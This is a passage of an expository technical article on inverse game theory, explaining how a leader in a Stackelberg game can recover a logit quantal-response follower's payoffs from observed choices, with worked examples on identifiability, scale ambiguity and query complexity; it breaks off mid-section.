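# Recovering a boundedly rational follower's payoffs from quantal-response behaviour in leader-follower games

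## The leader, the noisy follower and what is to be recovered

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it before choosing what to do. For example, an online shop posts its prices, and shoppers then decide what to buy. Similarly, a ranger service sets how often it will patrol each part of a park, and poachers watch the patrols before deciding where to set their snares. Inverse game theory tries to infer the players' payoffs from their behaviour, which is the reverse of the usual problem in game theory. The shop, for instance, could use its record of purchases at each price to estimate how much shoppers value each product.

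A follower's payoffs are easier to infer when he makes mistakes. If he always takes his best action, he reveals which action is best and little else. If he takes better actions more often, but not always, the frequencies also carry information about how much better those actions are. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) calls this the blessing of bounded rationality.

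### The game

The leader has m actions and the follower has n. The m × n matrices U and V give the leader's and follower's payoffs, respectively. The entry $v_{ij}$ is the follower's payoff when the leader plays i and the follower plays j. Wu and colleagues assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The leader need not settle on a single row. She can commit to a mixed strategy x, a probability for each of her actions, as a ranger service does when it patrols the north of the park on 70% of days. The follower knows these probabilities but doesn't know which row chance will draw, so what matters to him is the expected payoff of each action:

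$$\pi_j(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i v_{ij}$$

A small game with two leader actions and three follower actions is enough to show how everything works. One can picture a shop with two price lists and a shopper who picks one of three products. These are the follower's payoffs:

| | Follower action 1 | Follower action 2 | Follower action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader action 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leader action 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

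Suppose first that the follower is perfectly rational and always plays his best response, the action with the highest expected payoff. If the leader plays her action 1 with probability q, his three actions have expected payoffs of 0.1 + 0.7q, 0.5 − 0.1q and 0.3 − 0.1q. He takes action 2 when q is below one half and action 1 when q is above it. He never takes action 3, because it is always worth 0.2 less than action 2. By watching him long enough, the leader could find the switching point at one half, but she would never learn whether action 3 is slightly or much worse than action 2.

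### The logit rule

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the noisy follower to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. Their judgements followed the difference in intensity, but were somewhat random when the difference was small. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for such data, in which the probability of a choice is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities. With payoffs in place of intensities, the follower facing leader action 1 would choose with probabilities 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143.

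Goeree and colleagues point out two defects in this rule. It breaks down when payoffs are negative, and its predictions change when every payoff rises by the same amount. (Add 1 to each payoff in the row and the probabilities become 0.409, 0.318 and 0.273, although nothing about the choice is different.) Exponentials cure both. Under the logit quantal response rule, the follower chooses action j with probability

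$$y_j(x)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,\pi_j(x))}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(\lambda\,\pi_k(x))}$$

where λ, the rationality parameter, is a number from 0 upwards that sets how sharply his choices follow his payoffs. Dividing one probability by another and taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{y_j(x)}{y_k(x)}=\lambda\,(\pi_j(x)-\pi_k(x))$$

This equation makes the inverse problem tractable because it relates observable frequencies to payoffs. Economists have used the logit rule since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, for example to model how commuters choose a route. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), a study of repeated leader-follower games, calls the same behaviour maximum-entropy response or Boltzmann rationality, and machine-learning researchers call the formula the softmax.

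Two quite different stories about the follower lead to it.

In one story he misperceives his payoffs. He sees action j as worth $\pi_j + \varepsilon_j/\lambda$, where the errors $\varepsilon_j$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, and he takes whichever action looks best. The Gumbel is a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, for which the probability of a draw below t is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Suppose the error on action j happens to equal t. Action j then looks better than action k if $\varepsilon_k$ is below $t+\lambda(\pi_j-\pi_k)$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rival actions, and averaging over t with the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, gives

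$$y_j=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{-\lambda(\pi_j-\pi_k)}\Big)dt=\frac{1}{\sum_{k} e^{-\lambda(\pi_j-\pi_k)}}$$

The sum includes k = j, whose term is 1. Multiplying top and bottom by $\exp(\lambda\pi_j)$ gives the logit rule. Goeree and colleagues use a shortcut when there are only two actions. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the two-action logit formula.

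In the other story the follower perceives his payoffs correctly and randomises on purpose. He picks the distribution y that maximises

$$\lambda\sum_j y_j\pi_j-\sum_j y_j\ln y_j$$

The second term is the entropy of y, which is largest when he spreads his choices evenly. One can read it as a taste for variety, or as the effort he saves by not concentrating. With a multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative with respect to each $y_j$ to zero gives $\ln y_j=\lambda\pi_j-1-\mu$. So $y_j$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\pi_j)$, which is the logit rule again. The objective is strictly concave, so the maximum is unique. In the small game with λ = 5, the follower facing leader action 1 gives up about 0.071 of expected payoff by not always taking the best action, and gains entropy worth 0.105 on the payoff scale.

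An observer can't use choice frequencies to distinguish these explanations. The difference mostly affects which choices count as mistakes. Goeree and colleagues note that the noise may stand for bounded rationality or for unobserved influences on the payoff, and that economists usually take the latter view. On that view, a shopper who buys the "wrong" product may have had a good reason that the observer didn't see.

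### How sharply people choose

When λ is 0 the follower ignores his payoffs and chooses uniformly at random. As λ grows he approaches the best response. Against leader action 1 in the small game, his probabilities change like this:

| λ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.302 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 7.6 | 0.945 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
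| 16 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00007 |

Wu and colleagues treat λ as known, arguing that experiments with people have already measured it. They quote a value of 7.6 from studies of security games and a range of 4 to 16 from older experiments with matrix games, all for payoffs between 0 and 1. Behaviour changes greatly across that range, since the follower in the table would take action 3 about once in 14 rounds at λ = 4 and about once in 15,000 at λ = 16.

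The figure of 7.6 appears to go back to work that Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) describe at length in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. Participants saw eight gates, three of them guarded, and chose one to open. They knew the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward for opening an unguarded one and the penalty for getting caught. The λ that made the recorded choices most probable was 0.76 for data from an earlier study by James Pita and co-workers, and 0.55 for 80 new participants who each played 35 versions of the game.

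Payoffs in those games ran from −10 to 10, and λ only has meaning relative to a payoff scale, since doubling all the payoffs and halving λ leaves behaviour unchanged. The 7.6 comes from multiplying 0.76 by 10. But rescaling a range of 20 points to the interval from 0 to 1 means dividing payoffs by 20 and multiplying λ by 20, which gives 15.2 (or 11 for the new participants). These values still fall within 4 to 16. In the small game, however, the correction reduces how often the follower chooses action 3 from about one round in a hundred to one in nine thousand, so a leader who hopes to learn from rare choices would wait far longer for them.

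Even with the scale settled, a value of λ from one study may not suit another. The values for the two groups who opened gates differ by more than a quarter. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no reason in advance to expect a λ that predicts well in one experiment to predict well with other subjects and other ways of paying them.

### The small game played forward

With λ = 5, the exponents against leader action 1 are 4, 2 and 1, and their exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives choice probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Against leader action 2, the exponents are 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which give probabilities of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245.

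The noisy follower plays action 3, which the rational follower never played, in 4% of rounds when the leader plays action 1 and in almost a quarter of rounds when the leader plays action 2. In both cases the follower plays its own action 2 about 2.7 times as often as action 3, because action 2 is worth 0.2 more to it and exp(5 × 0.2) is 2.72. The leader can use this ratio to tell how much worse action 3 is for the follower.

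If the leader commits to a mixed strategy that plays each of her two actions with probability one half, the follower's expected payoffs are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.25, and he chooses with probabilities 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. These differ from the average of his responses to the two pure strategies, which is 0.467, 0.390 and 0.143. He responds to the mixture before her action is drawn, and the exponential makes his choice probabilities nonlinear in his expected payoffs.

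### What the leader does with the payoffs

A leader who knows V can work out her best commitment, and the answer depends on which kind of follower she expects.

If he plays best responses, she looks for the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. This is the commitment that gives her the highest payoff when he takes his best action and settles ties in her favour. Linear programming finds it efficiently. If he follows the logit rule, she looks for the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the x that maximises her average payoff over all his responses, weighted by how likely they are:

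$$\sum_{j} y_j(x)\sum_i x_i u_{ij}$$

That calculation is harder because the function can have several peaks. Yang and colleagues started their search for the highest one at 300 random points.

The two commitments can be far apart. Wu and colleagues give an example with two actions on each side, in which the follower always gets 0.9 from his action 1 and 1 from his action 2, whatever the leader does. If the leader plays her action 1, she gets 100 when he plays action 1 and 0.9 when he plays action 2. If she plays her action 2, she gets −99 and 1.1 respectively. Against a perfectly rational follower, she should play action 2 and get 1.1. But a logit follower with λ = 5 chooses his slightly worse option 38% of the time. Her average payoff per round would then be −36.7 from action 2 and 38.3 from action 1. Action 2 becomes the better commitment only when λ is above about 69, far higher than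 any value measured in people.

The payoffs in that example are deliberately extreme, but Černý, Lisý and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, find something similar in a small sequential game with less extreme payoffs. The leader's best commitment switches from one action to the opposite one when λ rises from 0.33 to 0.83, and some commitments that are optimal against a rational follower are close to the worst possible against a noisy follower with either value of λ. So the leader needs a good value for λ as well as for V.

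### Why this is not quantal response equilibrium

In game theory, the logit rule is best known from a different setting, in which all players choose noisily and expect the others to do so too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) studied this setting in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player applies the quantal rule to correct beliefs about the others' behaviour, so everyone's behaviour has to be solved for together, as a fixed point.

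Goeree and colleagues work through a case. Two players each choose D1 or D2 at the same moment. If they choose differently, the one who chose D2 gets 6 and the other gets 2, and if they choose alike both get nothing. Let p be the probability of D1. For a player who expects the other to choose D1 with probability p, D1 is worth 2 − 8p more than D2, and with λ = 0.4 the equilibrium condition is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.4\,(2-8p))}$$

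The unknown, p, appears on both sides of the equation. The solution is about 0.4, close to the frequency of 0.37 observed in a laboratory experiment with these payoffs. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where both players are perfectly rational, p would be 0.25.

A leader-follower game has no such loop. The follower sees the leader's strategy instead of having to guess it, and Yang and colleagues see no reason to add noise on the leader's side when software computes her strategy. Černý and colleagues add that methods for finding fixed points don't carry over, because the leader's problem is one of optimisation. For anyone trying to infer payoffs, the larger advantage is that the leader sets x herself and can try another strategy if she learns too little from the first. In a simultaneous game, the opponent's mixture is itself a product of play, so the observer can't choose it.

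### The inverse problem

Economists were inferring preferences from purchases long before anyone asked how to infer payoffs from play in games generally. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016), which first appeared in 2015, gave this problem its name. It assumes perfectly rational players and takes as data a correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play from which no player gains by deviating. If the structure of the game is known, its method finds, in polynomial time, payoffs that explain the pattern. If the structure is also unknown, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected.

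A rational player's choices yield only inequalities, which state that the chosen action was at least as good as each alternative. Payoffs of zero everywhere satisfy them all, and so does any positive multiple of a valid solution. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore had to rule out the all-zero solution by requiring each player's payoff parameters to add up to 1. Wu and colleagues cite earlier results for leader-follower games with a rational follower, in which the number of rounds needed to learn the leader's best strategy grows as a high power of the size of the game, and exponentially in the worst cases.

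A logit follower's log-odds give equations for its payoffs rather than inequalities. Other researchers had already used this for zero-sum games and for security games, where the payoffs have a simple form. Wu and colleagues extended it to leader-follower games with arbitrary payoff tables. The later *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) keeps the quantal-response follower but lets both players choose from continuous ranges of actions.

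In the version that Wu and colleagues study, the leader knows how many actions each side has, the value of λ, and that the follower uses the logit rule, but she doesn't know V. Each round is a query in which she commits to a strategy of her choosing and observes the response. She wants to learn V partly to compute her best commitment and partly to understand what the follower wants.

The leader observes the follower's play in one of two forms. In the idealised form she sees the whole distribution, so a single query with leader action 1 in the small game gives her the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. A shop with many customers comes close to this, provided that they value the products alike. In the realistic form she sees one action per round. After a hundred rounds of leader action 1 she might have counts of 84, 11 and 5, from which she has to estimate the payoffs 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. She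 can't identify these payoffs uniquely, even with perfect data, because a follower with payoffs of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in that row would behave identically.

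## Working out which payoffs the choices can reveal

A logit follower's choices leave his payoffs partly open, but they still reveal far more than a perfectly rational follower's would.

### What a rational follower gives away

When a rational follower answers the commitment x with action j, the leader learns that j was at least as good as every other action k:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i\,(v_{ij}-v_{ik})\ge 0$$

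For each pair of the follower's actions, the commitments that make the two equally good for him form a flat boundary. These boundaries divide the leader's possible commitments into best-response regions, one for each action that is a best response to some commitment. In the small game, the commitments range from q = 0 to q = 1, and the two regions meet at q = 1/2.

The position of a boundary depends only on the ratios of payoff differences. Action 1 is worth 0.4 more to the follower than action 2 against leader action 1, and 0.4 less against leader action 2. If the differences were 0.04 and −0.04, the follower would still switch at one half. Since many payoffs fit rational play equally well, *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026), which deals with two rational players, aims to estimate the whole set of payoffs compatible with their play.

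The leader learns even less about action 3. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) note in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that no commitment can make a rational follower play a strictly dominated action. She can conclude only that action 3 is never the best. It might be worth nothing to him whatever she does, or it might be worth 0.6 against leader action 1 and 0.2 against leader action 2. In the second case, he would prefer it to action 2 whenever she played action 1, but she would still never see him choose it.

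If a leader only wants her best commitment and can rely on the follower to stay rational, she needs to know just the regions. Finding them can still take a very large number of rounds.

### How long it takes to find the regions

With two leader actions, the search can be easy. The leader sees the follower play action 2 at q = 0 and action 1 at q = 1, so she tries the midpoint and keeps the half where the response changes. Ten such rounds locate the switching point to within about a thousandth.

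Letchford and colleagues extended this idea to any number of actions. The leader first plays random commitments until she has seen every action whose region is large enough to hit by chance. She then searches along a line between two commitments that draw different responses, which gives her one point on a boundary. More searches on short lines around that point give her enough points to fix the whole boundary. The number of queries grows as

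$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,n\log n+mn^2L$$

where ε is the share of all commitments that the smallest region takes up, and L is the precision in bits.

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, point out that ε can be as small as about $2^{-mL}$. With two leader actions (m = 2) and ten bits of precision (L = 10), that is about one in a million, so the leader might play a million random commitments before she hit the region. Instead of searching randomly, their method keeps an outer estimate of the region for each follower action and queries its corners. Because regions are convex, the estimate is complete if the follower takes the expected action at every corner. Any other response shows that the leader has missed part of the region's boundary. This method removes the exponential dependence on L and is efficient if either player has a fixed, small number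 of actions, but the number of corners can grow exponentially if both players' action counts grow together.

Peng and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid this in general. In their hard game, the leader has m actions and the follower has m + 2. One of the follower's actions is either never a best response or is a best response only in a tiny region, which may be in any of $\binom{m}{m/2}$ places. The regions don't overlap, so a query at one place gives no information about the others. The leader earns a great deal if the follower plays this action, so she can't know her best commitment until she has checked for the region. With 20 leader actions, there are 184,756 places to check. The number of queries still grows exponentially if she checks them in random order.

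These results relied on assumptions such as the follower breaking ties in whichever way the algorithm needs. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) removed these assumptions in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*. They also found games in which the method of Peng and colleagues fails, or needs exponentially many queries because its random commitments have too many digits. Their repaired algorithm still takes exponentially many queries when both players have many actions, which the lower bound shows is unavoidable.

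The problem is harder if a new follower arrives each round and the leader doesn't know what types of follower there are. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, measured her regret, the total payoff she loses compared with always playing her best commitment. If she sees only the followers' actions, her regret can reach the order of $2^{2L}$ even in games with just a few actions and types, where $L$ is the number of bits used to write each payoff. For 32-bit payoffs, that is $2^{64}$. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, assumed that the leader knows each type's payoffs and has to learn only how common the types are. Her regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, even if she sees only actions. So most of the difficulty comes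 from not knowing the payoffs.

A crowd of different rational followers also produces varied choices, so variety alone evidently isn't enough. The logit follower is easier to learn about because he takes every action with some probability under every commitment, and because a known formula connects that probability with his payoffs. If he has 22 actions, as in the hard game above, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and λ = 5, each action has a probability of at least

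$$\frac{1}{1+21e^{5}}$$

or about one round in 3,100, whatever the leader plays. She doesn't have to hunt for a hidden region. At λ = 16 the guarantee shrinks to one round in 187 million, so for a nearly rational follower it is worth little.

### From log-odds to payoff differences

Suppose that the leader plays a single action i and sees the follower's choice probabilities. Dividing the log-odds by λ gives the payoff difference between any two of his actions:

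$$v_{ij}-v_{ik}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{y_j}{y_k}$$

In the small game, take action 3 as the point of comparison. Against leader action 1 the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The log-odds of action 1 against action 3 are ln(0.844/0.042), or 3.0, and those of action 2 against action 3 are 1.0. With λ = 5, action 1 is therefore worth 0.6 more than action 3, and action 2 is worth 0.2 more. Against leader action 2 the probabilities are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, the log-odds are −1.0 and 1.0, and the differences are −0.2 and 0.2. With the last column set to zero, the recovered payoffs are:

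| | Follower action 1 | Follower action 2 | Follower action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader action 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Leader action 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The leader now has four numbers, where the rational follower gave her only the switching point. (The conversion from frequencies to sizes relies on the logit formula, and with a different distribution of errors the same frequencies would imply different payoffs.)

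### Row shifts

The recovered rows are lower than the true ones by 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, and the follower's behaviour is the same for both matrices. To see why, add a constant $c_i$ to all his payoffs in row i, with a different constant for each row if one likes. The expected payoff of action j against the commitment x becomes

$$\sum_{i}x_i(v_{ij}+c_i)=\pi_j(x)+\sum_i x_ic_i$$

The last term depends on x but is the same for every action j. In the logit rule it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(\lambda\sum_i x_ic_i)$, which cancels. It also doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so a rational follower would behave the same way too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the leader's strong Stackelberg equilibrium and her quantal Stackelberg equilibrium are both unchanged, because her payoff depends on V only through the follower's response.

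When λ is known, row shifts are the only ambiguity. Suppose two payoff matrices V and V′ predict the same choices. They then predict the same log-odds against each single leader action, so $v'_{ij}-v'_{in}=v_{ij}-v_{in}$ for every i and j. Rearranging gives $v'_{ij}=v_{ij}+(v'_{in}-v_{in})$, where the term in brackets is the same for every entry in row i. For a matrix with mn entries, choice data therefore cannot determine m row constants but can identify m(n − 1) numbers. The small game has two such constants and four identifiable numbers.

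The assumption that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 slightly narrows the range of possible constants. The entries in the first row span 0.6 and action 3 is the lowest, so its value there must be between 0 and 0.4. The entries in the second row span only 0.4 and action 3 is midway between the lowest and highest, so its value there can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. These limits come from the assumption, and the follower's choices contribute only the spans.

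Researchers meet the same constants whenever they infer payoffs from logit choices. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023), on learning the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium from the follower's actions, also concludes that the leader generally can't learn absolute payoffs. In games that run over many periods, choices can leave more of the payoffs undetermined. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider firms whose choices today change the state of the market tomorrow. Suppose a firm's current profit from each action in state s rises by h(s), an arbitrary number for that state, minus the discounted average of h over the states that might follow that action. The total value of every action in state s, counting future profits, then rises by exactly h(s), so the firm chooses as before. This is a row shift in total values, but it can change the differences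 in current profit between actions, since different actions lead to different states.

A payoff can be identifiable, meaning that perfect data would reveal it, and still be hard to estimate from the data available. Liu and Lin illustrate this with 2,204 quarterly observations of airline routes served by American and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so the data contain little about how American behaves without it. Some of American's payoff differences that depend on Southwest's presence were identifiable in principle, but even the easiest of these to measure had a plausible range of 52.7 units of log-odds, while the behaviour in the data spanned only 8.9. Leader-follower games have a similar problem with actions that the follower almost never takes. In the small game, with λ = 16 and leader action 1, the follower chooses action 3 only once in 15,000 rounds, although its value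 is just as identifiable as with λ = 5.

### Choosing a normalisation

Because an infinite number of matrices predict the same behaviour, the leader has to pick one to write down. Any rule for doing so is a normalisation. The two usual ones set a reference action to zero in every row, or centre each row so that its entries average zero. The centred payoffs come straight from the logarithms of the probabilities:

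$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\ln y_j-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln y_k\Big)$$

Here is the small game under different conventions:

| | Against leader action 1 | Against leader action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Action 3 at zero | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | −0.2, 0.2, 0 |
| Action 1 at zero | 0, −0.4, −0.6 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Rows centred on zero | 0.333, −0.067, −0.267 | −0.2, 0.2, 0 |

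A reference action is the natural choice when one of the follower's options is worth about the same to him whatever the leader does. For example, if a shopper can leave without buying, leaving can be the reference action, and every other entry is then the value of a purchase compared with no purchase. These entries also stay the same if the shop later adds a product, whereas centred entries all change because the average changes.

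Centring is better when no action is an obvious reference, and it is less sensitive to noise. Suppose that in a hundred rounds of leader action 1, the follower chooses actions 1, 2 and 3 84, 11 and 5 times. With action 3's payoff fixed at zero, the estimates for actions 1 and 2 are 0.56 and 0.16. If the follower had chosen action 1 instead of action 3 in one of those rounds, they would be 0.61 and 0.20. The centred estimates for actions 1 and 2 would move by less than 0.02, and the one for action 3 by about 0.03. The differences between actions are equally uncertain under both conventions, but an error in the count of a rare reference action shifts all the other estimates together.

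Under either convention, the entries in a column are not comparable across rows. With action 3 at zero, action 2 has the value 0.2 in both rows, although its true payoffs are 0.4 and 0.5. With action 1 at zero, its values are −0.4 and 0.4, but the follower's choices don't reveal whether he wants the leader to play action 2 so that he can respond with his own action 2. Differences between two of the follower's actions can be compared across rows. Action 1 is worth 0.4 more than action 2 in one row and 0.4 less in the other, so under every normalisation the leader can shift the follower's preference between them by 0.8.

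### Only the product of λ and V is identifiable

So far the leader has known λ. If she doesn't, she also can't determine the scale of the follower's payoffs, because the logit rule contains them only in the product λV. The choices in the small game fix the log-odds 3, 1, −1 and 1, and the leader must divide these by some λ to get payoffs. If she assumes λ = 10 when the true value is 5, she gets (0.3, 0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0), so every payoff difference is half its true size.

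Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) explain in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that an observer can't tell a careful player in a game with low stakes from a careless one in a game with high stakes, because both make the same choices. Over the range of 4 to 16 that Wu and colleagues quote for people, the recovered advantage of action 1 over action 3 against leader action 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.19.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no two can differ by more than 1, so λ must be at least as large as the largest log-odds, which here is 3. This assumption sets no upper limit on λ, because a very high λ would only imply that the follower cares little which option he chooses.

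A wrong λ makes the payoffs unreliable for any use that depends on their absolute size. In a test against known payoffs, the leader who assumed λ = 10 would report an advantage of 0.3 when the true value is 0.6. If one unit of payoff were worth $10, a shop would think a shopper valued one product $3 more than another when the real difference was $6. Comparisons between followers are also unreliable. Someone with an advantage of 0.6 and λ = 5 behaves exactly like someone with an advantage of 0.3 and λ = 10, so identical behaviour doesn't show that two people care equally.

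Predictions also go wrong if the follower's rationality changes and the leader learns the new level from another source. Suppose he gets more time to think and λ rises from 5 to 8. Against leader action 1, his odds of choosing action 1 over action 3 become exp(8 × 0.6), or about 122 to 1. A leader who had recovered a payoff difference of 0.3 would predict exp(8 × 0.3), or about 11 to 1. She would do better if she knew only that λ had risen by 60%, because she could multiply the observed log-odds by 1.6 without separating λ from V.

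The mistake does no harm when the same follower behaves as before. If the leader commits to playing each of her actions with probability one half, the halved payoffs give the follower's actions expected values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Multiplying these by the assumed λ of 10 gives exponents of 1, 1 and 0, so the predicted probabilities are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, the same as with the true values. The predictions are correct for every commitment, so the leader's quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is correct. Her strong Stackelberg equilibrium is also correct, because a rational follower's best action doesn't depend on the scale of his payoffs.

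The two errors cancel only because she used the same λ to estimate the payoffs and to predict behaviour. If a leader took V from another source and used a wrong λ, the error in λ would not cancel. This happens in the previous section's examples, where the best commitment switched as λ changed and the payoffs stayed fixed.

### Ways to fix the scale

One remedy is to measure λ separately, ideally by watching the same follower in a game whose payoffs are known, and then divide by it. Any error in λ carries over to the recovered payoffs. For instance, a leader who used λ = 7.6 for security games where the correct conversion gives 15.2 would double every payoff difference she recovered. Because λ varies between groups of people and between experiments, a figure from the literature gives at best a rough scale.

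Another is to fix the overall size of the payoff matrix by convention. The four log-odds in the small game, 3, 1, −1 and 1, have a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 3.46. If the leader requires the payoffs, measured with action 3 at zero, to have length 1, she divides by 3.46 and gets (0.87, 0.29, 0) and (−0.29, 0.29, 0), with an implied λ of 3.46. This works well for comparing the relative importance of payoffs, but it recovers the true λ only if the true payoffs have length 1, and here their length is 0.69.

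The most convincing remedy is to add a known payment. Suppose that the leader plays action 1 and gives the follower an extra 0.1 whenever he chooses action 2. The share of action 2 rises from 11.4% to 17.5%, and its log-odds against action 1 go from −2 to −1.5. A payoff change of 0.1 has moved the log-odds by 0.5, so

$$\lambda=\frac{0.5}{0.1}=5$$

The payment has to favour some actions over others. If the leader paid 0.1 for every action, every payoff in the row would rise by the same amount, and the follower's choice probabilities would not change.

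She doesn't even need to know λ if she measures payoffs in money. If a payment of $1 raises the log-odds by 0.5, an advantage with log-odds of 3 is worth $6. The shop's discount on one product is already such a payment. Liu and Lin similarly account for known transfers by subtracting their effect before solving for the payoffs.

The method assumes that the payment raises the follower's payoff by a known amount and changes nothing else. This could fail if higher stakes made him more careful, since λ would change during the measurement. Small payments also give imprecise estimates of λ. After 1,000 rounds with the payment of 0.1 and 1,000 without it, the standard error of the estimated λ would be about 1.3. A payment of 0.4, which makes actions 1 and 2 equally attractive, would reduce it to about 0.3.

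### The same ambiguities when both players move at once

Much of the recent work on recovering payoffs from logit choices concerns zero-sum games in which both players move simultaneously and choose by the logit rule. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the rationality parameter as known. Each player's log-odds then give equations for the payoffs averaged over the opponent's strategy. If the players have m and n actions, there are (m − 1) + (n − 1) equations, so a 10 × 10 game has 18 equations for 100 unknown payoffs. In a leader-follower game of the same size, the leader can play each of her ten actions in turn and obtain 90 equations, which determine the follower's payoffs up to an additive constant for each of her actions.

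Liao and colleagues make up the shortfall by assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the two actions, where d is small and the weights are unknown. The weights are then identifiable exactly when d of the equations are linearly independent (a rank condition). If this condition fails, the method estimates the whole set of weights that fit the observed play.

Virk and colleagues build on an earlier version of this work and drop the assumption that the rationality parameter is known. They write it as a temperature τ, the inverse of λ, and fix the scale by requiring the vector of weights to have length 1. Their method first finds the ratio of weights to temperature by least squares and then chooses the temperature that gives the weights the required length. It recovers both if and only if the rank condition holds and the players don't all choose uniformly at random.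 The ban on uniform play makes intuitive sense, because someone who picks every action equally often may be indifferent or may simply not be paying attention. (Once the length is 1, however, the rank condition already implies it. Weights that aren't all zero, put through equations of full rank, can't produce log-odds that are all zero.)

To show what a wrong temperature does, Virk and colleagues generated random 10 × 10 games with five weights and a true temperature of 2. They compared their method with that of Liao and colleagues, using 10,000 observations and averaging over 50 trials. The error is the distance between the estimated and true weights:

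| Method | Temperature assumed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | None | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 | 0.503 |
| Liao and colleagues | 4 | 1.045 |

The errors in the last two rows come almost entirely from the scale ambiguity, with very little from sampling noise. Assuming half the true temperature halves the estimated weights, which gives an error of 0.5 because the true weight vector has length 1. Assuming double the true temperature doubles the estimated weights and gives an error of 1.

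The method that was not given the temperature did slightly better than the one given the correct value, but it had other information. It assumed that the weights had a length of 1, which was their true length in the simulation. In a separate test, Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times that value. The temperature estimate changed in proportion, while the relative sizes of the weights stayed accurate. For a real player the true length is unknown, so without a payment or some other outside measurement, the method can recover only the relative sizes of the weights.

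## Choosing which leader strategies to play

A leader who knows λ still has to learn m(n − 1) payoff differences. She learns only n − 1 independent log-odds from each strategy, however often she repeats it, so she needs at least m different strategies. Wu and colleagues proved that m are enough if she sees the follower's full distribution each time and the strategies are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others (negative weights included). This number doesn't depend on how many actions the follower has, so a shop with two price lists needs two strategies however many products it sells.

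### Why m independent strategies are enough

Let x(t) be the t-th strategy the leader plays and y(t) the follower's response. Taking logarithms of the logit rule gives

$$\ln y_j(t)=\lambda\sum_i x_i(t)\,v_{ij}-c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the logarithm of the denominator. The leader can't calculate $c_t$ without knowing V, but it is the same for all the follower's actions. Now make the m strategies the rows of a matrix X, and the logarithms of the m responses the rows of a matrix ln Y. All the equations together are

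$$\lambda XV=\ln Y+c\,\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

where c is the column of unknown constants and $\mathbf 1^{\top}$ is a row of n ones. The matrix X is square, and it has an inverse exactly when the strategies are linearly independent. Multiplying by the inverse gives

$$V=\frac1\lambda X^{-1}\ln Y+\frac1\lambda X^{-1}c\,\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

The leader can compute the first term. The second term is the same in every column, so it only shifts each row by a constant, and she can set c to zero.

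In the small game, suppose the leader plays (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), where the first number is the probability of her action 1. The follower's probabilities are 0.522, 0.350 and 0.129 against the first strategy, and 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155 against the second. With c = 0, the recovered rows are (0.039, −0.361, −0.561) and (−0.384, 0.016, −0.184). Every entry is too low by 0.761 in the first row and by 0.484 in the second, so the differences within each row are correct.

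Wu and colleagues reach these equations through an optimisation problem. They look for the payoffs that minimise the cross-entropy between the observed and predicted responses:

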